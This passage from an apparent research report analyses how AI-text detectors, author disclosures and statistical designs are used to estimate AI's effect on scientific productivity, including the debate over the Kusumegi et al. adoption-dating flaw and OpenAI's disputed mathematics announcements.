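flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

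*Specificity* is the share of human-written texts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate. Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of papers and has a specificity of 99%. The share of papers that contain AI text is then about 21% (0.19/0.89) if the detector's sensitivity is 90%, but about 54% (0.19/0.35) if its sensitivity is only 36%.

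The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the papers the detector misclassified. If the detector's sensitivity is 36%, about 43% of unflagged papers contain AI text, so using them as the comparison group would probably make the estimated uplift too low. If its sensitivity is 90%, under 3% of unflagged papers contain AI text, and the error is small.

In October 2025, arXiv announced that it would stop taking unpublished review and position papers in computer science because AI had made them so easy to produce. Elazar and Antoniak used the correction to examine whether such papers contained more AI text than others.

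They analyzed titles and abstracts by fitting blends, as Liang and colleagues do, and by running Pangram. For papers from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT, they wrongly estimated from the blends that AI had written 13.1% of reviews (including position papers) and 1.9% of other papers. Pangram flagged none. They therefore corrected the blend estimates separately for each type of paper and left Pangram's results unchanged.

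A raw estimate of 30% would be corrected to 19% for reviews but 29% for other papers. For 2025, the corrected estimates were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers, compared with Pangram's figures of 43.3% and 23.3%. Reviews were more likely to be AI-written, but there were so many more papers of other kinds that Elazar and Antoniak estimate nearly six AI-written ones for every AI-written review.

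They assumed that their method missed no AI text, so the corrected figures are too low if it missed any. Pangram's figures could be too low for the same reason. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram caught 80% of the polished abstracts from 2023–2025. If it also catches 80% of the arXiv papers that contain AI text, its flagging of 23.3% of papers implies that about 29% contain such text.

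### Human writing that detectors flag

Papers from before ChatGPT make it fairly easy to measure false positives, since flagging one as AI-written is almost always a mistake. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts from a company that edits English for academics. Each had an original version by a non-native speaker and a version edited by a native speaker.

Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. On the originals from 2018–2022, their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. Pangram was not among the 13, so these results don't show how it performs on writing by non-native speakers.

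With false positive rates like these, an uncorrected comparison could make researchers in one country look like heavy AI users because of how they write English. The surplus-word method is less vulnerable to this error because it compares each country's papers with earlier papers from the same country. Analysts who use classifiers can measure error rates separately for each group. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this for web pages, with separate rates for English and other languages and for texts of different lengths.

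A detector with a low false positive rate can still be useless if it misses most AI text. Binoculars, one of the 13, wrongly flagged almost none of the old manuscripts. But in *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), it caught fewer than 1% of proofs by the most advanced models. At that detection rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero, so a tiny error in the detection rate or the false positive rate would greatly change the estimate.

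### AI text that detectors miss

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a reliable list of recent papers that used AI. One option is to test a detector on papers that disclosed using it. Originality.AI, the detector Wolfrath and colleagues used, flagged only six of the 15 articles (40%) in *JAMA Network Open* that disclosed AI writing help. Some of the other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% threshold.

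With only 15 papers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. Suppose the false positive rate was 1%, about the middle of the range before ChatGPT became popular. The 11.3% of articles flagged in March 2025 would then imply a prevalence of 26% if the sensitivity was 40%, but the prevalence could be from 15% to 69% across the plausible range of sensitivities. Wolfrath and colleagues decided they had too few disclosures to calibrate the detector.

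Authors who disclose may also use AI differently from those who don't. If undisclosed users let the model write more of the text, the detector will catch more than 40% of them, and prevalence will be lower than 26%. If they remove the signs of AI, it will catch fewer, and prevalence will be higher.

The other option is to create AI text and see how much of it a detector catches. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra did this with mathematics. They took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from arXiv papers of 2019–2021, deleted one passage at a time, and had one of 15 models write the missing passage from the rest of the paper. They then compared Pangram 4 with three detectors they had trained themselves. One works from the paper's source code in LaTeX (the typesetting language of most mathematics papers), another from text extracted from the PDF, and the third, called SnapJudge, from an image of the page.

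The table shows how many passages by the five most advanced models each detector caught. The last four rows use a threshold at which the detector would wrongly flag only 0.1% of human passages.

| Detector | Proofs caught | Ordinary paragraphs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, own labels, LaTeX | 36% | 80% |
| Pangram 4, own labels, PDF text | 32% | 69% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold, PDF text | 66% | 87% |
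| Specialised detector, LaTeX | 94% | 96% |
| Specialised detector, PDF text | 88% | 92% |
| SnapJudge, page image | 92% | 93% |

Pangram 4's labels identified only about a third of the AI proofs, although its makers report a detection rate above 99% on other kinds of text. Much of the shortfall came from the threshold for those labels, since Pangram's scores separated AI proofs from human ones better than its labels did. Anyone who applies Pangram to mathematics and assumes the advertised detection rate will greatly underestimate AI use.

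The specialised detectors benefited from training on text from the same models that wrote the test passages. When Huang and colleagues left one model out of the training of a smaller version of SnapJudge and then tested it on that model's proofs, it caught 81% of them on average, down from 88%. Sensitivity will probably keep falling as new models appear, unless someone retrains the detector.

The detectors also flag text that people wrote and AI polished. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.005% of human text, they still flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews of this kind. These flags are errors only if the analyst is looking for text that AI wrote, rather than for any use of AI in the writing.

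Huang and colleagues then estimated how much of the mathematics on arXiv was written by AI. They sampled papers from every month since 2018, randomly chose one proof and one ordinary paragraph from each paper, and ran the LaTeX detector on them with a threshold meant to flag 0.01% of human-written passages. It flagged essentially nothing in papers from before 2023. In mathematics papers from August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the paragraphs.

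False positives can't explain those figures, because the detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT. Its main error is missing AI text. SnapJudge catches at least 82% of AI passages at the same false positive rate. If the LaTeX detector does as well on real papers, AI wrote at most about 21% of the proofs. Pangram 4, using its own labels, would catch 36% of those AI-written proofs and so flag only about 8% of the same sample.

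The 17.6% is a share of proofs, not papers. If AI wrote two of a paper's ten proofs, one proof sampled from it has only a one in five chance of being AI-written, so the share of papers with at least one AI-written proof is probably higher. In some of those papers, the model may only have written up an argument that a mathematician had already found.

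## Telling help with writing from help with the research

An AI-text detector may flag a paper because a model polished the text, but miss one in which a mathematician wrote up a model's proof by hand. The second paper matters far more when estimating how much AI speeds up research.

### Four kinds of paper

Papers fall into four groups, depending on whether AI wrote the text and whether it produced the result (the ideas, proofs, code or analysis). Many papers fall between these groups because AI did only part of the writing or produced only part of the result.

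| Text | Result | What a detector does | What a disclosure usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Leaves it unflagged, apart from false positives | Nothing, or an explicit denial |
| AI | Human | Flags it, if AI wrote enough of the text | Often nothing, because many rules exempt editing |
| Human | AI | Misses it | AI's role, if the authors admit it |
| AI | AI | Flags the text but gives no information about the result | Sometimes only the help with writing |

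*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) is a small example of AI help with a text that a person wrote. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote all the text himself but used a model to find historical examples, search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography. Readers know about this help only because he disclosed it.

He also describes a paper with AI-written text and no result, which he came across while reviewing for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference. Some experts scored it positively after reading its polished first pages, but the proofs further on had no substance.

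Even a perfect detector of AI text can lead to a very poor estimate of uplift. Suppose that, of 1,000 research groups, 500 use no AI, 300 use it only for writing, 100 only for research, and 100 for both. Groups that use AI for research finish 13 projects a year and the others finish 10, so the true uplift from research help is 30%. The detector flags the 400 groups that use AI for writing, which average 10.75 projects a year. The other 600 average 10.5, so an analyst who compares the two sets of groups would report an uplift of about 2%.

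Statements that specify what AI did would solve much of this problem. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read every new arXiv paper in classical analysis or representation theory from one week in September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no AI statement, six reported that no AI was used, eight reported help only with language, typesetting or figures, and 53 reported help with the mathematics.

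Of the 61 papers that disclosed AI use, 53 reported substantive assistance, and De Bie thinks the true number was higher. About 35% of the papers in his sample reported AI help with the mathematics, while the detector built by Huang and colleagues flagged 17.6% of proofs in mathematics papers from August. The gap may arise because the samples differ and because a paper with AI help may contain only one AI proof among many. It could also arise if mathematicians rewrite a model's argument in their own words.

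### Two signals in the same economics papers

Fourie noted whether the authors disclosed AI use in the economics working papers he studied. He also ran each paper's introduction and a section of its body through a detector trained on economics prose.

Disclosure and detector flags rarely coincided. The detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed it, which implies that only about 7% of the papers with at least one signal had both. Flagged papers were still somewhat more likely to disclose AI use than papers overall, about one in 14 of which did.

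The main reason is probably that the signals measure different things. Most disclosures were about research tasks such as coding, which leave no trace in the prose of an introduction. Authors also often don't mention that a model polished their text.

Fourie also looked for traces of AI in the analysis. Researchers who run many statistical tests sometimes apply a correction, because some tests will look significant by chance. Models tend to suggest common corrections such as Holm's, while economists have favoured others. The corrections that models suggest have become slightly more common than their earlier trend predicted, but Holm's appears in well under 1% of papers, too few to identify AI users.

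### More human assistants on papers that disclose AI

Fourie then asked whether papers with each signal credited more human research assistants, the junior staff who clean data and write code. Senior economists with large grants have more assistants whether or not they use AI, so he compared papers by the same economist:

named assistants = economist + series and quarter + field + β × disclosure + γ × detector flag + text length

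The first term removes each economist's usual number of assistants. Suppose one economist credits two assistants on a paper that discloses AI use and one on a paper that doesn't, while another credits four and three. The difference is one for both economists. The next two terms adjust for what is typical of each working-paper series in each quarter and of each field. The last adjusts for text length, because longer texts give the detector more to analyze.

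| Compared with the same economist's other papers | Named assistants | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Any disclosure of AI use | +0.548 | +5.3 |
| Disclosure of help with the research | +0.679 | +6.8 |
| Disclosure of help with writing only | −0.098 | +0.8 |
| Detector flag | −0.131 | −0.7 |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The 0.679 is large compared with the average of 0.83 assistants credited in papers without a disclosure.

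AI help with coding is associated with more human coders. Fourie's explanation is that AI makes each analysis faster, so teams do more of them. Suppose a study needs ten analyses that each take an assistant ten hours, for a total of 100 hours. If AI halves the time per analysis, ten analyses take 50 hours, but 25 take 125 hours. Consistent with this explanation, about 70% of the extra pages in papers that disclosed AI help were in appendices, where economists put additional checks.

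The result is still only an association. Economists may use AI more on large projects, which would have had more assistants anyway, and teams that keep careful records may be more likely both to name assistants and to disclose AI use. Papers disclosing only writing help don't credit more assistants, as they should if record-keeping were the whole explanation. But there were only 68 of those papers, compared with 361 that disclosed research help, and Fourie had not planned this comparison in advance.

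Most of the evidence also comes from a few outlets. Fourie used 24 series, but disclosures are so concentrated that they carry about as much information as 3.3 equally informative series. A change in how one or two outlets handle acknowledgements could therefore affect the result. The result also depends partly on large teams, because excluding papers that credit more than eight assistants reduces the overall difference of 0.548 by about two-fifths.

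The 0.679 figure counts names, not hours or results, so it does not measure uplift. It does point to a possible error in other estimates. If papers that disclose AI use contain more analyses and also had more assistants, an analyst who compares analyses per author will credit AI with some of the assistants' work and overestimate the uplift.

### An informative disclosure

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best algorithm without randomness was very slightly slower.

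Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes a disclosure by researchers who write that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra at a mixture of Ultra and Max effort settings. They describe their own part as carefully verifying the work, then simplifying and clarifying it.

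An analyst learns from this which task AI did and with which tool, how much of the thinking it supplied, and what the humans checked. A detector could not have provided most of that information, and it might have failed to flag the paper if the authors rewrote enough of the text.

The quoted statement doesn't include how long the model ran, how many attempts it needed or how long the checking took. The researchers also couldn't have known how long the work would have taken without AI. Aaronson mentions that his wife spent about two years on the problem, but she didn't solve it, so two years isn't how long it would have taken.

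*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, has a more typical AI acknowledgement. It names two models that "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with drafting and exposition. Readers can't tell whether "some proofs" means a minor lemma or the main theorem. Kretschmer found the same problem at SODA, which required disclosure but didn't define the requirement clearly. Only a few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful.

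Vagueness doesn't have to be dishonest. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes several ways in which authors come to understate AI's role:

- Terms like "substantial assistance" have no precise limits, so authors choose the more flattering reading.
- They remember the final draft, which they wrote, better than the early conversations with a model that shaped the argument.
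- They compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever a model produces, not with someone who works without AI.

Loi argues that authors face the most pressure to understate AI's role in their most important work, but he gives no data, and Khanna, Putterman and Song are a counterexample. If he is right about most authors, disclosures will leave out AI's largest contributions and make its effect look too small.

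### Forms and taxonomies

A form can prompt authors to remember and report uses of AI they would otherwise leave out. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents one that turns an author's answers into a disclosure statement. Authors rate AI's help as none, low, medium or high for six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They can add notes on what the AI did and where. Other fields cover the tools and versions, the data given to the AI, safeguards, and human review of the output.

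While designing the form, Ahmetoglu and colleagues interviewed 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI disclosure. One said it would never occur to her to declare language help, then remembered that she had also used AI to think of titles. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often couldn't remember a week later whether an idea was theirs or the model's.

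Researchers tested DAISY, a form for disclosing AI use, on 31 academics, who wrote statements about their own papers with and without it. The statements written with DAISY were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The academics were no less comfortable with them. But a more complete statement isn't necessarily more accurate, and the researchers had no independent record of what the AI had done. The volunteers also didn't have to worry about how an editor or reviewer would react.

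Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, proposes sorting AI contributions into four levels instead of asking only whether authors used AI:

1. A **tool** carries out computations that people specify.
2. An **assistant** suggests options, and people decide.
3. A **collaborator** generates hypotheses or designs experiments, and people validate them.
4. An **autonomous discoverer** does the research from start to finish, and the main findings come from it.

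At the third and fourth levels, authors would have to identify the system, its role and its known limitations, and explain how humans validated its work. The minimum spanning tree paper doesn't fit neatly into one level. Its main ideas came from AI, as at level four, but people checked and reworked them, as at level three.

The levels also don't measure uplift. Caparelli Piochi gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a mere tool, yet a prediction can save a laboratory months of experiments. A level-three collaborator might suggest a hypothesis that the scientists would soon have thought of themselves.

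Someone estimating uplift would need five pieces of information about each use of AI:

| Field | Minimum spanning tree disclosure | DAISY | Caparelli Piochi's levels three and four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Main ideas | Six activities, with notes | AI's role |
| Tool | Model and effort settings | Name and version | System identifier |
| Share of the work | "Entirely generated by AI" | None, low, medium or high | Only roughly, from the level |
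| Human checking | Verified, simplified and clarified | Review steps | How humans validated the work |
| Time saved | Not stated | No field | No field |

The last two fields belong together, because checking uses up some of the time AI saves. Suppose a project would take 400 hours without AI, including 100 for one proof. With a model's help, the author gets the proof in five hours, but checking it takes another 35. The project now takes 340 hours, an uplift of 18%. An analyst who doesn't know about the checking would calculate 305 hours and an uplift of 31%.

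DAISY's ratings can't replace hours, because authors may use "medium" and "high" differently. Authors could record the hours they spend working with the AI and checking its output as they go. The 100 hours they would have needed to write the proof themselves would still be a guess, and METR's study of programmers showed that such guesses can be very wrong. Writing down the guess before starting would at least keep the AI's success from influencing it.

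### When AI gets too much credit

Researchers may want to play down AI's role, but companies that sell AI have an incentive to play it up. In August 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of its Astra model. It originally described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected. One result improves the best limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct and said the problem seemed systematic.

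Another result concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Astra settled a long-standing question by showing that at least one group can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge said that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, so humans had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

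OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It corrected the announcement and planned small updates to the paper. The revised version of OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would also be misleading. It states that the model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

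That shows who produced the proofs, but Miller was complaining about where the ideas came from. The critics have the better case on that point, since a human author would also have to cite the earlier papers. But Astra did contribute something. The question about groups was still open seven years after the second of those papers, and human mathematicians also build proofs from other people's ideas.

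The claim of "no progress" inflates estimates of uplift because it makes the alternative without AI look too slow. Suppose AI settled the question in 2026, and mathematicians building on the earlier papers would have settled it in 2030. AI then brought the answer forward by four years. An analyst who believes the field was stuck might assume 2050 instead and credit AI with 24 years, six times the correct figure.

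Leaving out failures exaggerates AI's contribution in another way. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the cost of each solution, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If OpenAI had also spent $200 on each of 990 problems the model couldn't solve, the cost per solution would be $20,000.

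In September, nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The idea came from OpenAI's response to an open letter by its critics, but Hairer (2026) stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and independent of the company. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It asks companies to search the literature and cite whoever first had an idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently. It also asks them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. When companies release many results at once, it asks them to report how they chose the problems and how many similarly difficult problems the models failed to solve.

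OpenAI adopted part of this for its next large release, on 6 October. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published rules for citations and revisions, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

These records describe the resources AI used in far more detail than most researchers do, but nobody knows how long mathematicians would have needed, so there is nothing to compare the three hours with. The records also cover only results that a company chose to showcase. An analyst who studied AI's effect on mathematics through such announcements would probably overestimate what AI contributes to a typical paper and miss most of the papers in which mathematicians used it without saying so.

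## Comparing users with non-users when use is hidden

Few analysts have records as detailed as those AGMAI requests. Most have only a list of researchers who show some sign of AI use, such as a disclosure or a detector's flag, and they compare those researchers' output with everyone else's.

### How hidden users change the answer

Suppose, as before, that AI raises output by 30%, from ten papers to 13. Of 100 researchers, half use AI, but now only one user in ten discloses it, at random. The five disclosers average 13 papers. The other 95 researchers include 45 hidden users, and they average:

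(45 × 13 + 50 × 10)/95 ≈ 11.4

The disclosers therefore look only about 14% more productive than their silent colleagues (13/11.4). If 90 of the 100 researchers use AI, nine disclose it, which leaves 81 users and 10 non-users in the silent group. That group then averages (81 × 13 + 10 × 10)/91 ≈ 12.7 papers, and the disclosers look about 3% more productive.

More generally, if the true uplift is u and a share c of the comparison group uses AI:

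apparent uplift = (1 + u)/(1 + c × u) − 1

With a true uplift of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Researchers who use AI | One user in ten discloses | Half disclose | Nine in ten disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

If an analyst repeated this comparison as AI use spread from 10% to 90% of researchers, the apparent uplift could fall from 27% to 3%, and the analyst might conclude that AI had stopped helping. Even if nine in ten users disclosed their use, the estimate at 90% adoption would still be less than half the true figure.

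Disclosure is unlikely to be random, though. If the five disclosers are the heaviest users and finish 16 papers each, while all 50 users still average 13, the apparent uplift is 42%. The two errors cancel if the disclosers finish about 14.7 papers each, but an analyst who sees only the disclosures can't tell whether they do.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the five disclosers used AI only for editing and finished 10.5 papers each, while the hidden users had AI help with the research, the group that reported no AI use would average 11.6 papers, and AI would appear to reduce output by 9%.

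### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers who use AI may have been more productive than non-users before they adopted it. Economists often account for this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in each group's output. If AI users went from 12 papers to 15 while non-users stayed at 10, the estimated gain is three papers, and the earlier gap of two doesn't affect it.

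This doesn't remove hidden users from the comparison group. If AI adds the same number of papers for every user, then:

measured gain = true gain × (share of recorded users who use AI − share of comparison group who use AI)

In the first example, all the researchers who disclose AI use do use it, but so do 47% of those who don't disclose any. The measured gain is therefore 3 × (1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.6 papers instead of three.

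Difference-in-differences also assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without AI. Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, show that this assumption can hold for the real users and non-users but fail for the recorded ones if errors in the record are related to how people's output was already changing. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, make no assumptions about the errors and find that the estimate can have the wrong sign, as it does in the editing example.

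### Dating adoption by the first flagged abstract

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They left out papers on AI itself because that field was growing unusually fast.

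The study followed researchers who had posted at least four papers in 2018–2021 and counted each researcher's monthly preprints from January 2022. To detect AI use, it modeled each abstract as a mix of human and AI text, much as Liang and colleagues did, and flagged abstracts posted after December 2022 with an estimated AI share above 10%.

When an abstract was flagged, all of the paper's authors counted as adopters from that month on. The comparison group was authors with no flagged abstract by June 2024. Each got a randomly chosen "adoption" month so that their output could also be compared before and after it.

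| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +36.2% | +52.9% | +59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | +37.7% | +89.3% | +88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | +23.7% | +40.0% | +46.2% |

These figures come from the supplement. The article gives 43.0% for Asian-named authors at Asian institutions on arXiv, but the supplement lists that figure for everyone with an East Asian name.

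The size of the gain also depends on the statistical model. In a linear model, adopters posted 0.83, 0.66 and 0.55 extra papers a year on the three servers. Authors in the sample had averaged 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 papers in 2022, so the gains were roughly 35%, 40% and 30%. The percentage gain for SSRN is about half the one in the table.

Results also changed with the detector's threshold. When Kusumegi and colleagues flagged only abstracts with an AI share above 50%, the gains fell to 20% on arXiv, 16% on bioRxiv and 43% on SSRN. They attribute the drop to the strict threshold, which moves lighter AI users into the comparison group or dates their adoption too late. Hidden users would lower the estimated gains, but so would a flaw in how the study dates adoption.

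### A 25% gain from no effect

In May 2026, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet identified that flaw in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. An author who posts more papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged that month, so the date of "adoption" depends on output.

A hypothetical author posts papers at random times, averaging 0.5 a month, and each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged. AI has no effect on this author's output.

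1. Every month before the first flag is, by definition, a month without one. A month with no papers always qualifies. A month with one paper qualifies 80% of the time, and a month with two papers 64% of the time.
2. The months before the first flag are therefore disproportionately months with few papers. If output follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, they average 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 papers.
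3. The months after the first flag can contain any number of flagged papers, so they average the usual 0.5.

Output appears to rise by 25% (0.5/0.4). The month of the first flag averages about 1.45 papers. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded that month from their overall estimate, but this doesn't raise the low average of the months before it. Comparing the author with people who are never flagged doesn't correct for this either, because all of their months lack flags and so their average stays low throughout.

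In this model, the false gain depends only on p, the share of papers that the detector flags:

false gain = 1/(1 − p) − 1

The error is 11% if the detector flags one paper in ten and 43% if it flags three in ten. A perfect detector that flagged the same share of papers would produce the same error, because the dating rule causes it.

Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose output AI did not affect. Their statistical tests found a positive effect 99.8% of the time when they dated adoption from the first time an author's work was flagged for AI use, and 4.9% of the time, about what chance would produce, when they assigned the dates at random.

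They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the AI detector with triggers that reveal nothing about AI use:

| What counted as adoption | Average coefficient | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| First abstract containing *data*, *paper* or *find* | 0.37 | 45% |
| First paper chosen at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector in a period before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

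The coefficients are natural logarithms, so 0.36 is a gain of 43% (e^0.36 − 1). The last gain is probably smaller because the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT existed. A stricter threshold also flags fewer papers, so the dating flaw can explain the smaller gains under the 50% threshold just as well as hidden users can.

Renault and colleagues conclude only that this design would show a gain whether or not AI affects output. The comment has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*. According to RITM, Renault's research centre, the published version adds a test with an inverted treatment, which produced a similar pattern.

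### The reply

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the dating rule creates a false gain but argue that this gain is too small to explain their result.

They first object to the placebo tests. If AI raises output, authors post more papers after adopting it, so a random flag is more likely to land on one of those papers, and the placebo estimate would include part of the real gain. Consistent with this, adopters in their study were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among authors "treated" by placebo flags as chance would predict.

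The placebo results of Renault and colleagues offer some support. They flagged 10%, 20% and 30% of papers at random and got coefficients of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, while the formula predicts 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. The excess could come from a real gain from AI or from productive spells that authors have for other reasons.

Because the flag rate also matters, Kusumegi and colleagues flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, 14.7%. The detector's coefficient was higher than the one from random flags by 0.119, or about 13%. With the 50% threshold, which flagged only 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183, or about 20%. The dating flaw alone can't explain why the detector's coefficient was higher, or why the difference was larger when it flagged fewer papers.

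They also tried four designs that avoid the flaw:

| Comparison | Estimated gain | Same comparison before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors flagged in 2023: their output in January–June 2024 against January–June 2022 | 17%, or 25% with the 50% threshold | −0.9%, or 0.0% |
| Newly flagged authors against authors with the same output that month and no flag so far | 7% | Not significant in any month |
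| An author's output in one quarter against the AI content of their papers in the previous quarter | Positive on all three measures of AI content | Negative on all three, not significant |
| Adoption dated by the most AI-like abstracts against adoption dated by the least AI-like | 15% | Zero or negative |

The 2022–2024 comparison avoids the flaw by dating adoption in one year and measuring output in others. But it has no comparison group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would count as an effect of AI.

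The 7% estimate compares two groups with no earlier flag, so output in the months before adoption is equally low for both and the false gain cancels. Some people in the comparison group adopt AI later, which lowers the estimate if AI helps them. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore call the estimate a lower bound on the association.

The quarterly comparison does not require an adoption date. Its placebo results are imprecise, but a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that their 95% intervals exclude the positive estimates for the ChatGPT period.

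In the last comparison, both rules flag 0.2% of papers, so the false gain should be the same for both. If the detector's score were unrelated to productivity, it wouldn't matter whether the flagged abstracts were the most or the least AI-like.

### How much of the gain is left

The published event study can't show how large the gain is, because the same method gives gains of a similar size for authors who used the word *data*. But the later tests make it unlikely that the dating flaw explains the whole association. In the three designs that give a percentage, the gain is between 7% and 25%.

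A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. At a flag rate of 14.7%, the formula gives a false gain of about 17%. Removing that from the published 36% gain for arXiv leaves 16% (1.36/1.17). Renault and colleagues tested only arXiv, but the study dated adoption in the same way on bioRxiv and SSRN, so those larger gains are probably inflated too.

The differences between groups of authors are even less certain. If the detector flags 30% of one group's papers and 10% of another's, the formula gives false gains of 43% and 11%. Kobak and colleagues found that biomedical abstracts from China and South Korea show more signs of AI than those from the UK. The larger estimated gains for authors with Asian names could therefore come partly from a higher flag rate, even if AI helps everyone equally.

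None of these designs shows that AI caused the gain that remains. A biologist might win a large grant in early 2023, hire two researchers and start using ChatGPT to keep up with the writing. Her output would rise because of the grant, but she would look like a successful adopter in all four designs. AI-like prose didn't predict higher output before ChatGPT was released, but that doesn't rule out this problem, because people whose output was about to rise may have been the keenest to adopt ChatGPT afterwards.

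Kusumegi and colleagues say they don't claim any of their estimates is causal, as they had warned in the original article. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of research on AI in publishing, reaches the same conclusion about the whole literature. The association may also be weaker elsewhere. In *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), the authors whose AI-assisted writing increased most published only slightly more papers after ChatGPT's release.

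Hidden users, by contrast, lower these estimates. Suppose AI raises output by 20%, and 30% of the comparison group uses it without being flagged. The apparent gain would fall to 13% (1.20/1.06). Dating adoption by the first flag, at a flag rate of 14.7%, would then raise the apparent gain to about 33%. Correcting only one of the two errors could therefore move the estimate further from the truth.

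### More papers, more chances to look like a user

In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) studied journal articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They chose 12 words that had at least tripled in frequency between 2021 and 2025, and classed an author as an AI-assisted writer if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They did not date adoption by an author's first flagged paper.

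The researchers matched 53,709 AI-assisted writers with the same number of other authors who had similar publication records before ChatGPT. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

This rule could also be more likely to class productive authors as AI-assisted. Suppose half of all authors publish one paper after ChatGPT's release and half publish three. None had used a marker word before, and every new abstract has a 20% chance of containing one, whether or not AI was involved. The rule then classes 20% of the one-paper authors as AI-assisted, but 49% of the three-paper authors (1 − 0.8³). Those classed as AI-assisted average 2.4 papers and the others 1.8, an apparent gain of 36% even though AI had no effect on output.

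Matching authors on their earlier publications doesn't prevent this, because the difference arises later. The false gain could also grow over time. Marker words were most common in 2025, so authors who published a lot that year were most likely to be classed as AI writers. The example exaggerates the problem for authors who had used some of these words before, and it doesn't show how much of the 72% is false.

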